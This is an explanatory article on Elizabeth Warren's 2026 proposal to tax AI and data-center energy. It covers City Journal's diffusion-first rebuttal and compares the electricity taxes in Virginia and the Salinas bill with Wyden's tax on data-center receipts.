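# City Journal's Rebuttal of Elizabeth Warren's Proposal to Tax AI

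## What did Elizabeth Warren propose in May 2026?

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, published an essay in Time magazine on May 27, 2026 calling on the United States to tax artificial intelligence and spend the money on health care, education and jobs. She sees AI infrastructure as a place to collect the public's share of the gains, and one of her taxes would fall on the energy that data centers use. Two days later, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute think tank, published a reply titled *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026). City Journal argues that policy should encourage AI's diffusion, meaning its spread into everyday use by firms, workers and public bodies, and should not tax the infrastructure that makes AI useful.

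### Units of power and kinds of tax

A data center is a building full of computers used to train and run AI models and to run other online services. The same building may run a chatbot, store a hospital's records and stream films, so a tax on data centers also applies to services other than AI unless lawmakers write it to distinguish between them. Warren uses both "AI data centers" and "data centers" and does not explain how she would make that distinction.

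Operators usually state the size of a data center in megawatts, which measure how much power it can draw at any moment. Utilities bill in kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is the electricity used by drawing one kilowatt (a thousandth of a megawatt) for one hour. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

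A tax on electricity can use megawatts to determine which sites owe it and kilowatt-hours to determine how much they owe. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. The 100-megawatt site above would pay $8.76 million a year if it ran at full capacity all year.

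A charge like this is an excise tax, a tax on a particular good or activity, such as the federal tax of 18.4 cents on each gallon of gasoline. A company owes an excise tax whether or not it makes a profit. This matters for AI because a company can use large amounts of electricity to run its models without making a profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for example, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from a policy center at Vanderbilt University.

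A capital gains tax is a tax on the profit from selling something, often shares or property, for more than it cost. Without a sale there is generally no tax, so a founder whose shares rise from almost nothing to $1 billion owes nothing on the increase while holding them. A wealth tax is a yearly tax on what a person owns, whether or not they sell any of it. At a rate of 2%, the founder would owe $20 million a year on the $1 billion holding.

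### Warren's argument

In the full text, published in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren for TIME* (2026), Warren begins by describing an economy that already favors the very rich and warns that AI could widen the gap. She writes that AI is creating dozens of billionaires while companies lay off workers in its name and data centers push up utility bills, by as much as 267% over five years for families living near large ones. Technology executives predict that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks. Warren allows that some of this may be hyperbole, but she says AI is already changing the labor market.

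She then argues that AI founders and early investors get rich because their shares rise in value, and that they avoid the tax they would owe if they had earned the same money as salary. Warren writes that some of the wealthiest Americans pay lower tax rates than a Boston public school teacher. Such comparisons depend heavily on whether unsold gains count as income, and Warren complains that the tax code doesn't count them.

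Warren also argues that the tax code encourages companies to replace people with AI. A company pays payroll tax on its workers but gets tax breaks for investing in technology, which she calls a penalty for hiring human beings. How far tax law actually favors machines is a separate question.

Warren wants to raise revenue so that, if millions of people lose their jobs, the government can pay for universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee, and stronger unemployment insurance to support families until they find work. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a family can lose its coverage as well as a paycheck in a layoff. Besides taxes, she wants rules against harms such as cyberattacks, action on AI's demand for energy, and closer scrutiny of private credit, the lending outside ordinary banks that finances many AI deals.

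Warren closes the essay by arguing that the public helped make AI possible and therefore deserves a share in its success. She writes that developers trained their models on human creativity, federal research money paid for part of the underlying science, and data centers stand on American land and draw on a shared electric grid.

That last claim justifies a tax differently from the argument about layoffs. A tax meant as insurance against mass unemployment is only as well founded as the forecast behind it. Andrew Lautz, then director of tax policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, made this point about the progressive AI tax plans in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He said they make sense if AI proves to be the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web, but nobody yet knows whether it will. The claim to a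 public share, if it is valid, applies once AI makes a lot of money, even without layoffs. But the same reasoning would cover medicines, smartphones and much else that grew out of federal research, so it supports taxing profitable companies and their owners more readily than it supports taxing AI alone.

### The taxes on her list

Warren names five measures. Four of them would apply across the economy and need no legal definition of AI.

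| Measure | What the tax falls on | What Warren specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Company profits | Higher taxes and fewer loopholes |
| Capital gains tax | Profit from selling assets | Higher taxes |
| Corporate minimum tax | Profits of the largest corporations | A stronger version of the existing tax |
| Wealth tax | What the richest people own | That the country needs one |
| Excise tax on data-center energy | Energy that data centers use | A "reasonable" tax, with larger sites paying more |

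Congress passed the minimum tax in 2022. It requires the very largest corporations to pay at least 15% of the profits they report to their shareholders. Warren helped pass it and regards a stronger version as a way to close loopholes. Her Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2021 went further on the wealth tax than the essay does. It would have charged 2% a year on net worth above $50 million, and more on billionaires.

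The measures would also fall on different groups. Ramzanali lists an electricity tax among the taxes that data-center operators, owners, investors and cloud providers pay. Higher corporate, capital gains and wealth taxes are listed as general reforms, which businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs pay. City Journal's stated objection is to taxing infrastructure, which applies far more to the energy tax than to the others, so someone could fully accept it and still want a wealth tax.

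Warren presents the energy tax as a first step in taxing AI companies directly. She writes that trillion-dollar companies control or operate most AI data centers, and that a well-designed tax would focus on the companies that can afford it: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." She does not specify whether all data centers would pay the same rate per kilowatt-hour or larger ones would pay a higher rate. Under a single rate, a site that uses ten times the electricity would pay ten times the tax. The size of a data center is also not a reliable guide to who can afford the tax, because a small start-up may rent computing power inside an enormous one, while a trillion-dollar company may spread its work over many modest ones.

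Warren's essay also gives no rate for the energy tax, no size above which a data center would owe it, and no estimate of the revenue. *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*, a NOTUS survey of the party's competing plans, called her plan "light on specifics" but judged that it would likely raise substantial funds. Nobody can check that judgment without a rate. Salinas expects the 1-cent tax in her own bill to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about five dollars per American. Universal health care and a jobs guarantee would cost far more, so an energy tax near that rate could fund only a small part of Warren's program, and most of the money would have to come from her other four measures.

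Some press accounts were unclear about how these proposals relate. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) cited the data-center tax as an example of the "bigger and bolder" taxes Warren wanted. In her essay, that phrase refers to unnamed ideas beyond the data-center tax. The energy tax is the part she calls reasonable.

Warren writes that families could recoup some of AI's gains while America "continues to stay competitive in the AI race." She cites no evidence that the country would stay competitive. Such evidence would be hard to supply without knowing the rate, since a tax of a tenth of a cent and a tax of ten cents would have very different effects on where companies build. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, took the opposite view in Roll Call. He said that taxing AI would slow development or move it elsewhere, and that he would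 rather see the decisions made in America than in China. He gave no figures either. Republicans were not united. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad."

Warren's plan is far from the most restrictive among Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data-center construction until the country has guardrails on AI. Warren sympathizes with the communities fighting for such moratoriums, but she doesn't ask for one, and her tax depends on the data centers running.

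### Before and after the op-ed

Warren had been scrutinizing data centers' electricity use for months before she proposed to tax their operators. In December 2025 she and two other Democratic senators began investigating whether data centers were raising household power bills, and wrote to seven companies, including Google, Amazon and Meta (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role*, 2025). In March 2026 she and Hawley asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, to require data centers to report their energy use. The agency replied that it planned a mandatory survey, its first of this kind, according to an April statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress would need to know how much electricity data centers use to estimate what a tax on it would raise.

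In the weeks after the op-ed, Warren argued in an interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Sen. Warren Calls for AI Tax*, that Congress should act now, before layoffs leave people without health care. She also gave a reason unrelated to jobs, which was that data centers already have a "real impact." She made much the same argument in a June post, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *If AI could disrupt half the workforce, we can’t wait*, writing that companies profiting from AI should help cushion the disruption, starting with a tax on data centers.

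By September, Warren had turned to the tax breaks those companies already receive. Almazora (2026), in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, reports that Warren led letters, also signed by Senators Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley, to the heads of the four companies. The senators asked how much each company had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 tax law, which made full bonus depreciation permanent. Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it goes into service instead of spreading the deduction over many years. Meta's federal income tax bill fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, although its profit barely changed. The company spent $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centers and other AI work. These figures suggest a connection but don't establish how much of the fall came from deductions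 on data centers.

Part of Warren's spending agenda reached draft legislation on October 23, when Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists Warren as a co-sponsor. The bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend them for longer in downturns, and pay "transition wages" to workers who retrain after losing a job to AI. The same day, Wyden released a separate draft that would end several tax breaks for data centers and impose an excise tax on their operators. The committee's document presents these data-center taxes as Wyden's own. As Leddy describes the version Wyden outlined in August, the excise tax would fall on operators' gross receipts, whereas Warren's would fall on the electricity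 they use.

Warren's most recent statements on AI have been about finance. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) reported in October that she had warned of safety and financial risks in Anthropic's planned public offering. In November she extended the warning to the whole financial system. She had already written in the op-ed about an AI bubble that could end in another crash. By early December 2026 she had introduced no bill of her own to tax AI or data centers, although she sits on the Finance Committee. The proposal before Congress closest to her energy tax was Salinas's, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

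## What did City Journal argue in reply?

City Journal is a quarterly magazine of urban affairs. The Manhattan Institute has published it since 1990, and Brian C. Anderson edits it. It became known for articles on policing, welfare and city government. It now also covers technology, and during 2026 it has regularly defended AI and the data centers that AI runs on.

City Journal published its reply to Warren on May 29. The magazine's website has only the headline and summary line, and directs readers to Substack for the rest. Neither the headline nor the summary line includes a reason for the magazine's objection to taxing AI infrastructure.

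City Journal had argued the same position more fully on May 21, in *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*. That article doesn't mention Warren or a tax on electricity, so it shows the magazine's general view on taxing AI but not what it later wrote about her plan.

On May 21, City Journal criticized the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which Democratic strategists, former Obama and Biden officials and center-left technologists had launched the week before. Its founders worry that AI could concentrate wealth, weaken workers' bargaining power and put many people out of work. Their preliminary proposals include a larger safety net, stronger labor protections and higher taxes on capital, meaning the shares, property and equipment that people and companies own. City Journal complains that these are old left-wing ideas repackaged. The same complaint could be made about much of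 Warren's list, since she introduced a wealth-tax bill in 2021, before the AI boom. But her energy tax is new, and an old idea can still be a good answer to a new problem.

### Growth before distribution

City Journal's central claim is that AI has to produce gains before anyone can share them, and that it will produce large gains only if firms, workers and public institutions use it widely. Even a powerful model does little for incomes until people use it, for example when an accounting firm uses it to finish the same audits in fewer hours and takes on more clients.

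The magazine then argues that the main limits on wide use of AI are likely to be energy, data centers and the capital needed to deploy it at scale. It doesn't explain how a tax would tighten those limits, but the usual economic reasoning is that a tax on electricity makes data centers more expensive to run, so investors expect lower returns and build fewer of them. Computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive, and some customers decide that AI isn't worth the price. For example, a dental practice that pays $95 a month for an AI scheduling service and saves $100 of staff time would keep the service if the price rose by 1%, but drop it if the price rose by 6%. The harm from a tax therefore depends on how much it raises prices and how many customers are close to dropping AI.

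City Journal concludes that governments should first make it easier to build data centers and energy projects, remove needless regulatory barriers to adoption, and protect the incentives to invest. "Only then does the question of distribution become salient," it writes. It grants that distribution matters, but warns that there will be far less to distribute if policy holds the technology back.

The magazine also expects widespread use of AI to spread some of the gains without redistribution. AI could give ordinary workers and small businesses specialized knowledge they once had to hire experts for, so more people could do higher-value work or start a company. Whether AI helps workers in this way or mostly enriches its owners is a factual dispute with its own evidence.

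City Journal makes a similar claim about government. It describes public administration as slow and labor-intensive, and suggests that AI could help agencies issue permits faster, clear backlogs, detect fraud and deliver better services, which it says may be the most underappreciated part of the debate. This bears on distribution, because faster agencies help anyone who needs a permit or a benefit payment, including people who own no shares. But the magazine names no agency that has achieved this. Better administration would help Warren's programs work, but it would not fund them, since even a faster unemployment office needs money to pay benefits.

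### How large the gains might be

To show what is at stake, City Journal cites an estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that widespread adoption of generative AI could raise global GDP by roughly 7% over the next decade. GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and generative AI is AI that produces text, images or computer code. Goldman's economists published the forecast in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release and three years before the magazine used it. A 7% gain over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Because the forecast assumes widespread adoption, it provides no evidence about whether a tax would prevent that adoption.

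Later estimates range widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, arrived at a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by its value, and that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of that, or about 4.6% of all work. He put the average cost saving on that work at about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade, and he expected GDP to rise by around 1% once he allowed for extra investment. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

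The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel gave a high estimate in *AI and Growth* (2024). They calculated that if AI raised productivity as much as electricity did in the 1920s and computers did around 2000, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years that compounds to between 8% and 14%, more than Goldman forecast.

All these figures predate the AI models of 2026. Acemoglu's in particular depends on how much work AI takes on. If companies used it profitably for 20% of all work with the same average saving, the productivity gain would be more than four times as large. This supports City Journal's point that the size of the gain depends heavily on how widely people use the technology. The magazine also allows for a lower forecast, noting that even a modest rise in productivity growth would noticeably improve living standards.

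Rough arithmetic shows that a larger forecast gain strengthens the case against a tax. If the United States gained 7% on an economy of about $30 trillion, Americans would have an extra $2.1 trillion a year by the end of the decade. Salinas expects her 1-cent tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. If the tax reduced that gain by 0.1%, the country would lose more income than the government collected. With Acemoglu's 1% gain, the tax would have to reduce the gain by about 0.6% for the lost income to match the revenue.

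A large forecast makes a tax less likely to deter anyone, even though it also looks like a strong argument for City Journal. Investors who expect a share of $2.1 trillion a year have little reason to abandon a data center over a tax that costs the whole industry $1.76 billion. Meta alone spent about 40 times that sum on capital projects in 2025. The forecast alone can't show whether a tax would deter investment, because that depends on how investors respond to a particular rate, and Warren has not named one.

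### The China shock

City Journal supports its warning with a comparison to the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing in the 1990s and 2000s. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), they attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. In later work, they found that the damage to the hardest-hit places lasted well over a decade.

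City Journal accepts these findings but objects to the lesson people drew from them. It thinks policymakers should have learned that economic change can be disruptive and that workers need better help adapting to it. Instead, it writes, people too often treated the episode as proof that trade itself was a bad idea, and it fears they will make the same mistake about AI.

The comparison also supports Warren's case. Economists had long argued that trade makes a country richer overall, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Washington put growth first by opening the market, then provided little compensation. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that government benefits rose in the exposed areas but replaced only a small part of the lost income. Someone who remembers that might well want the money for displaced workers in place before the layoffs. City Journal also wants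 better help for these workers, but it doesn't explain who would pay for it.

The rebuttal is stronger on how to raise the money. Few economists who wanted more help for displaced factory workers wanted to pay for it with tariffs, because tariffs reduce the trade that makes the country richer. A tax on data-center electricity has a similar drawback, since it falls on an activity that produces the gains from AI. A government could pay for the same retraining out of general taxes.

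### Facts and priorities

City Journal's conclusion rests partly on empirical claims, including that energy, data centers and capital are what limit the use of AI. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* also treats diffusion as the bottleneck, but emphasizes different causes. It compares AI with electricity, which took decades to spread, and argues that regulation and institutional design strongly influence how fast a technology spreads. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the work around them. If AI is similar, many companies will be slow to benefit however cheap computing power becomes, and a tax on electricity will matter less than City Journal fears. The magazine partly allows for this when it calls for fewer regulatory barriers to adoption.

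Another factual claim is that wide use of AI would benefit workers as well as owners. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends a version of this claim, arguing that new tools raise workers' pay by making them more productive. Its example is the digital spreadsheet, which freed accountants from adding up columns by hand and let them do more valuable analysis. The example shows that a tool can take over part of a job and leave the worker better off, but not what happens when a tool takes over nearly all of a job, which is what Warren fears.

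City Journal also assumes that taxes of the kind it criticizes would reduce investment enough to matter. Whether such a reduction counts against a tax depends on the tax's purpose. Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an April editorial, criticized taxes intended to slow the replacement of workers and called this an attempt to hold back the tide. Slower investment would be the goal for someone who wants to protect jobs by delaying AI. Warren would see it as a drawback, because she wants her energy tax to raise money and it would raise the most if data centers kept growing. An electricity tax at a given rate would have the same effect on investment in either case, but Warren has a reason to keep the rate low.

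Even if City Journal is right about all of this, its conclusion still depends on a judgment about what matters more. For example, the country might have to choose between 7% more income, most of it going to people who are already rich, and 6.5% more with guaranteed health coverage for everyone who loses a job. An economic study can't settle which is better, because the answer depends on whether someone cares more about total income or about families in trouble. City Journal tries to avoid this choice by arguing that growth leaves more to distribute later. That works only if someone does distribute it, and the magazine offers no plan for doing so.

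The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, warns against designing tax policy around just one of the many ways AI could affect the economy. This is a problem for both sides, because Warren's program relies on a forecast of mass layoffs and City Journal's relies on a forecast of large, widely shared growth.

### Which of Warren's taxes the argument reaches

The May 29 summary line is about infrastructure. In the May 21 article, the magazine objects more broadly to any tax that reduces the returns to investment, and it lists higher taxes on capital among the center's stale ideas. By that reasoning, it would probably oppose all five of Warren's measures, though some are much more closely connected to data centers than others.

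| Warren's measure | How it could slow the building of data centers | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Excise tax on data-center energy | Each site costs more to run | Direct |
| Higher corporate income tax and minimum tax | Companies keep less of the profit from a new site | Fairly close |
| Higher capital gains tax | Investors keep less when they sell their shares | Indirect |
| Wealth tax | Founders and rich investors have less money to invest | Indirect |

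An electricity tax raises the yearly running costs of a particular data center, so an operator deciding whether to build a 100-megawatt site in Ohio would factor it in. A wealth tax doesn't affect those costs. If a founder owes $20 million on shares worth $1 billion, the company's data centers are as profitable as before. The founder may sell some shares to pay the tax, and pension funds, foreign investors and others who don't owe it can buy them.

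A wealth tax could still do some harm to AI investment. Start-ups often depend on a few rich backers who are willing to risk money for years, and a yearly tax on their fortunes makes that less attractive. It might also encourage founders to leave the country. These effects would mainly influence who starts and funds new companies. They do much less to support the claim that a tax would leave America short of data centers, since the largest operators are established companies that can pay for construction from profits and borrowing.

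Some critics of narrow AI taxes would tax capital more. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argues in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that AI's gains are likely to keep going disproportionately to capital, which the government already taxes more lightly than labor. It says closing that gap would probably do more for the federal budget than a narrow tax on AI. Cato denies that capital is undertaxed, so critics of an AI tax don't agree on an alternative.

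### Data centers in the magazine's other writing

The reply to Warren was one of many City Journal pieces that sided with AI's builders in 2026. In February, City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) dismissed predictions of disaster and complained that they make it harder to advance important technology. A March newsletter from City Journal (2026) quoted the writer Danny Crichton on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to pause data-center growth. The bill's sponsors want AI companies to share their wealth with the public, and Crichton answered that the companies already do so through corporate tax, their employees' income tax and property tax on data centers. The corporate tax point is weak for AI companies that don't yet make a profit. In early May, City Journal's *What the Data Center Debate Gets Wrong* (2026) described the backlash as increasingly disconnected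 from the policies that govern the effects of data centers. Over the summer, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York halted new large data centers for a year. A Manhattan Institute newsletter that summer promoted a City Journal article by Stu Smith, who traced part of the opposition to chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America. The same newsletter carried a column by Allison Schrager, a senior fellow at the institute, who argued that such bans reduce growth but also wrote that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. Companies couldn't escape a federal tax like Warren's by moving to another state.

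### Whether sharing has to wait

Congress doesn't have to wait for AI's gains before passing a tax, though City Journal is right that nobody can share gains that don't exist. A tax on electricity collects nothing until a data center is running, and it collects more as the industry grows. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who called for an AI tax in the same week as Warren, made a similar point in an op-ed reported by Common Dreams. He wrote that if AI use grows quickly and layoffs grow with it, revenue from an AI tax would rise too.

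The early history of the car shows that a technology can grow fast despite a small tax. Oregon introduced the first state gasoline tax in 1919, at 1 cent a gallon, and by 1929 every state had one. Over the same decade, the number of registered motor vehicles in the United States more than tripled. Drivers might have bought even more cars without the tax, but it didn't stop cars from spreading. The comparison is too favorable to Warren's plan in one respect, because states spent much of the money on roads, which made cars more useful, whereas she would spend hers mostly on health care, education and jobs. A data-center tax that paid for power lines would be a closer parallel.

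Waiting also wouldn't remove the deterrent that worries City Journal. A company that builds a data center in 2027 hopes to earn money from it for many years. If its investors believe that Congress will tax AI heavily once it succeeds, they will expect a lower return even before any tax exists. The magazine's reasoning about incentives therefore applies to a tax in 2035 as well as to one in 2027. A low rate that companies trusted Congress to keep could discourage them less than years of argument about future taxes.

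City Journal could fairly answer that nobody can trust a low rate to stay low. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) calls for a "reasonable" energy tax, then writes that the country shouldn't be afraid of bolder taxes, including ideas that "sound radical today." That gives investors good reason to treat the first rate as a starting point. The federal gasoline tax began at 1 cent in 1932 and is now more than 18 cents, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

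City Journal's allies have a political reason to think about distribution sooner. In *How to Build a Pro-AI Majority*, adapted from City Journal, Arm and Speer warn that AI is losing public support, without which America will squander its advantages. They cite a poll in which New Yorkers backed a moratorium on data centers by more than two to one. In *Don’t Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*, Meigs cites a count of more than 70 communities that moved to restrict or reject data-center projects in the first four months of 2026. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour makes a project somewhat more expensive, whereas a ban stops it. If people would accept more data centers in return for a visible share of the money, a modest tax could help AI spread, but people who object to noise or higher power bills may not change their minds over a federal program.

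People who want a tax now also fear that the chance will pass. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* says there is limited time to tax the ownership of AI companies and warns that missing the chance could lead to corrupt backroom deals. Congressman Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) argues that the country could face unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and needs a mass employment program that a tax on AI can fund. Others see less urgency, partly because many AI companies are not yet profitable, Roll Call reported. In a column that the Manhattan Institute circulated, Schrager argued that so far, at least, remote work explains the poor job market for new graduates better than AI does.

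A law could allow for both possibilities. TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026) proposes first taxing capital and labor equally, then adding a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent body would set the rate according to how much unemployment AI was causing, or how real wages were changing. If AI destroyed many jobs, the rate would rise. If it didn't, the rate could fall below zero, and the government would encourage AI use by paying people to use it. In the paper's comparison of several policies across two possible futures, only this one made people better off in both. Congress could pass such a law now without deciding whether Casar or Schrager is right, but before the independent body could set a rate, it would have to work out how many of the graduates without jobs had lost out to AI and how many to remote work.

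## What would a tax on data-center electricity look like, and what would it cost?

Warren named no rate for her energy tax, but other lawmakers have written similar taxes in enough detail to work out the cost. Virginia has charged data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 1, 2026, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Salinas's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour nationwide. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, an August white paper from Wyden's staff, would instead tax gross receipts, meaning all the money a data center takes in before subtracting costs.

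| | Virginia | Salinas bill | Wyden white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tax falls on | Electricity used | Electricity used | Operator's gross receipts |
| Rate | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | A "low single-digit rate" |
| Size threshold | At least 1 megawatt | More than 1 megawatt | None in megawatts, but exemptions for some small sites |
| Power the site generates itself | Included | Included | No separate rule |
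| Use of the money | State general fund, up to $600 million a year | Five federal funds in equal shares | Undecided |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force until July 1, 2028 | In House committees | Staff proposal; public comments closed August 31 |

### Virginia's tax

Virginia's tax came out of a budget dispute. The state exempts data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment, and the two chambers of its legislature disagreed over that exemption as a June 30 deadline approached. The House of Delegates proposed keeping it. The Senate's finance committee suggested a fee on data centers' diesel generators, which its staff expected to raise $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The final budget kept the exemption and added the electricity tax. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the budget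 on June 30, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*.

The exemption is worth much more to the industry than the tax costs it. Operators saved about $1.94 billion on $33.2 billion of purchases in fiscal 2025, according to *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. The savings figure is based on companies' own reports and varies with how much they build each year. If it is accurate, an operator saves about $58 million on each $1 billion of equipment. A 100-megawatt center running at full load owes about $9.6 million a year under the new tax, so the savings on $1 billion of equipment cover roughly six years of the tax. A company building a large AI data center in Virginia is still better off with both the exemption and the tax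 than it would be with neither.

The law applies to facilities that mainly store, manage or process digital data, whether or not they run AI. It leaves out sites that mainly provide internet access or communications. Whoever pays the utility account owes the tax, which appears as a separate line on the bill. In a building that many companies share, the landlord may owe the tax, and Donnellan expects operators to review their contracts to see how much of it they can pass on to tenants.

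Operators also owe the tax on electricity they generate themselves, so a company can't avoid it by installing gas turbines beside the building. The rule makes no exception for solar panels, and the rate is the same at midnight as on a hot afternoon when the grid is strained. Virginia's tax gives operators a reason to use less electricity, since cutting a site's load by 1 megawatt all year saves about $96,000 in tax. But it gives them no reason to use cleaner electricity or to shift their use to times when the grid is less strained.

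Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax, a limit it reaches when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, equivalent to drawing 6,230 megawatts around the clock. The state's budget assumes the full amount in both years, but the industry may not be large enough yet. News From The States cites a legislative audit that put the industry's use at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, based on forecasts of peak demand. If data centers drew that much power every hour of the year, the tax would raise only about $487 million. To reach the limit, their use would need to have grown by at least 23% since then, which is plausible given how fast companies are building.

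The following year, operators get back any tax collected above the limit, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each paid. If Virginia's data centers used 80 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get back up to $280 million, lowering the effective rate from 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to as little as 0.75 cents. Once the industry passes the limit, its total tax bill, after refunds, stops growing however much more electricity it uses, whereas Warren wants a tax that will "scale with AI's impact."

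In October, the State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax, told a state Senate committee that it had received about $26 million for power used in July and August, when it should have received about $100 million (Scott 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average load of about 1,600 megawatts, less than a third of the audit's figure for 2024. Electricity use is very unlikely to have fallen that far, so late payments or confusion over which sites owe the tax are more likely explanations. A federal tax could have the same problem in its first months.

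Virginia has used the money much as Warren would. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, notes that it helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people but warns that this could give the state a stake in more data centers. The $600 million limit reduces that stake, because the state collects nothing more once it reaches the limit. Cornett, a Republican lawmaker, plans a bill to give the proceeds to household electricity customers instead, but Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill*, reports that leaders of the Democratic-controlled state Senate think it is unlikely to pass. The legislature may reconsider the tax in 2027 anyway, because a state study of the sales-tax exemption and other ways to raise revenue is due this month.

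### The Salinas bill

Salinas's bill is simpler than Virginia's law because it has no limit on revenue, no refunds and no end date. A facility owes the tax if it mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and its power capacity or peak load exceeds 1 megawatt. The tax applies to all of the facility's electricity, including the first megawatt. A site with exactly 1 megawatt would owe nothing, while one that ran at 1.1 megawatts all year would owe about $96,000. A small operator near the threshold would therefore have good reason not to exceed it.

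The Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas estimates in *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026) that each of the five funds would receive about $352 million a year. The funds pay for roads and transit, loan guarantees for energy projects, protecting public land and waterways, building housing for the poorest households, and cleaning up hazardous waste. The housing fund's budget would more than double. None of the money would go to the health care, education or unemployment insurance that Warren wants to fund.

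Her revenue estimate of $1.76 billion implies that American data centers use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. They used about that much in 2023, before much of the current building boom, so the tax would probably raise more than she projects. Virginia would need to use nearly a third of that electricity to reach its own limit.

The federal tax would come on top of state taxes. Virginia's law adds its charge to all other taxes, and Salinas's bill gives no credit for taxes paid to a state. Before any refund, a data center in Virginia would owe a total of 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $18.4 million a year for a 100-megawatt site running at full load.

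The bill, H.R. 10102, went to the House Ways and Means Committee and two others, according to Techstrong IT. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Salinas will have to introduce it again.

### Wyden's tax on receipts

Wyden's staff aimed their tax at hyperscalers, the few companies that run enormous networks of data centers. Taxing receipts makes this harder because when a company trains an AI model in its own data center, no customer pays for the computing, so the data center may record no receipts.

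The white paper proposes a minimum taxable amount based on the data center's costs. The government would add up rent, wages, electricity and part of the cost of the building and equipment, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on that total or on actual receipts, whichever was larger. The minimum would apply to companies with, for example, more than $25 billion of data-center assets. It would also apply where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services takes more than half of a site's capacity, so a giant company couldn't avoid it by renting.

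A company would owe no tax on its own small computer room if it doesn't sell AI or cloud services. Small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler would also be exempt. All but the largest companies would get a reduction for equipment in use before 2024. If a fifth of a site's assets dated from 2023, its tax would fall by 20%.

Wyden would also deny new data centers some existing tax breaks, including bonus depreciation. His staff asked the public how to spend the money from the new tax. Wyden's own priority, which is close to Warren's, is direct help for people harmed by the spread of AI.

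### Making bigger data centers pay more

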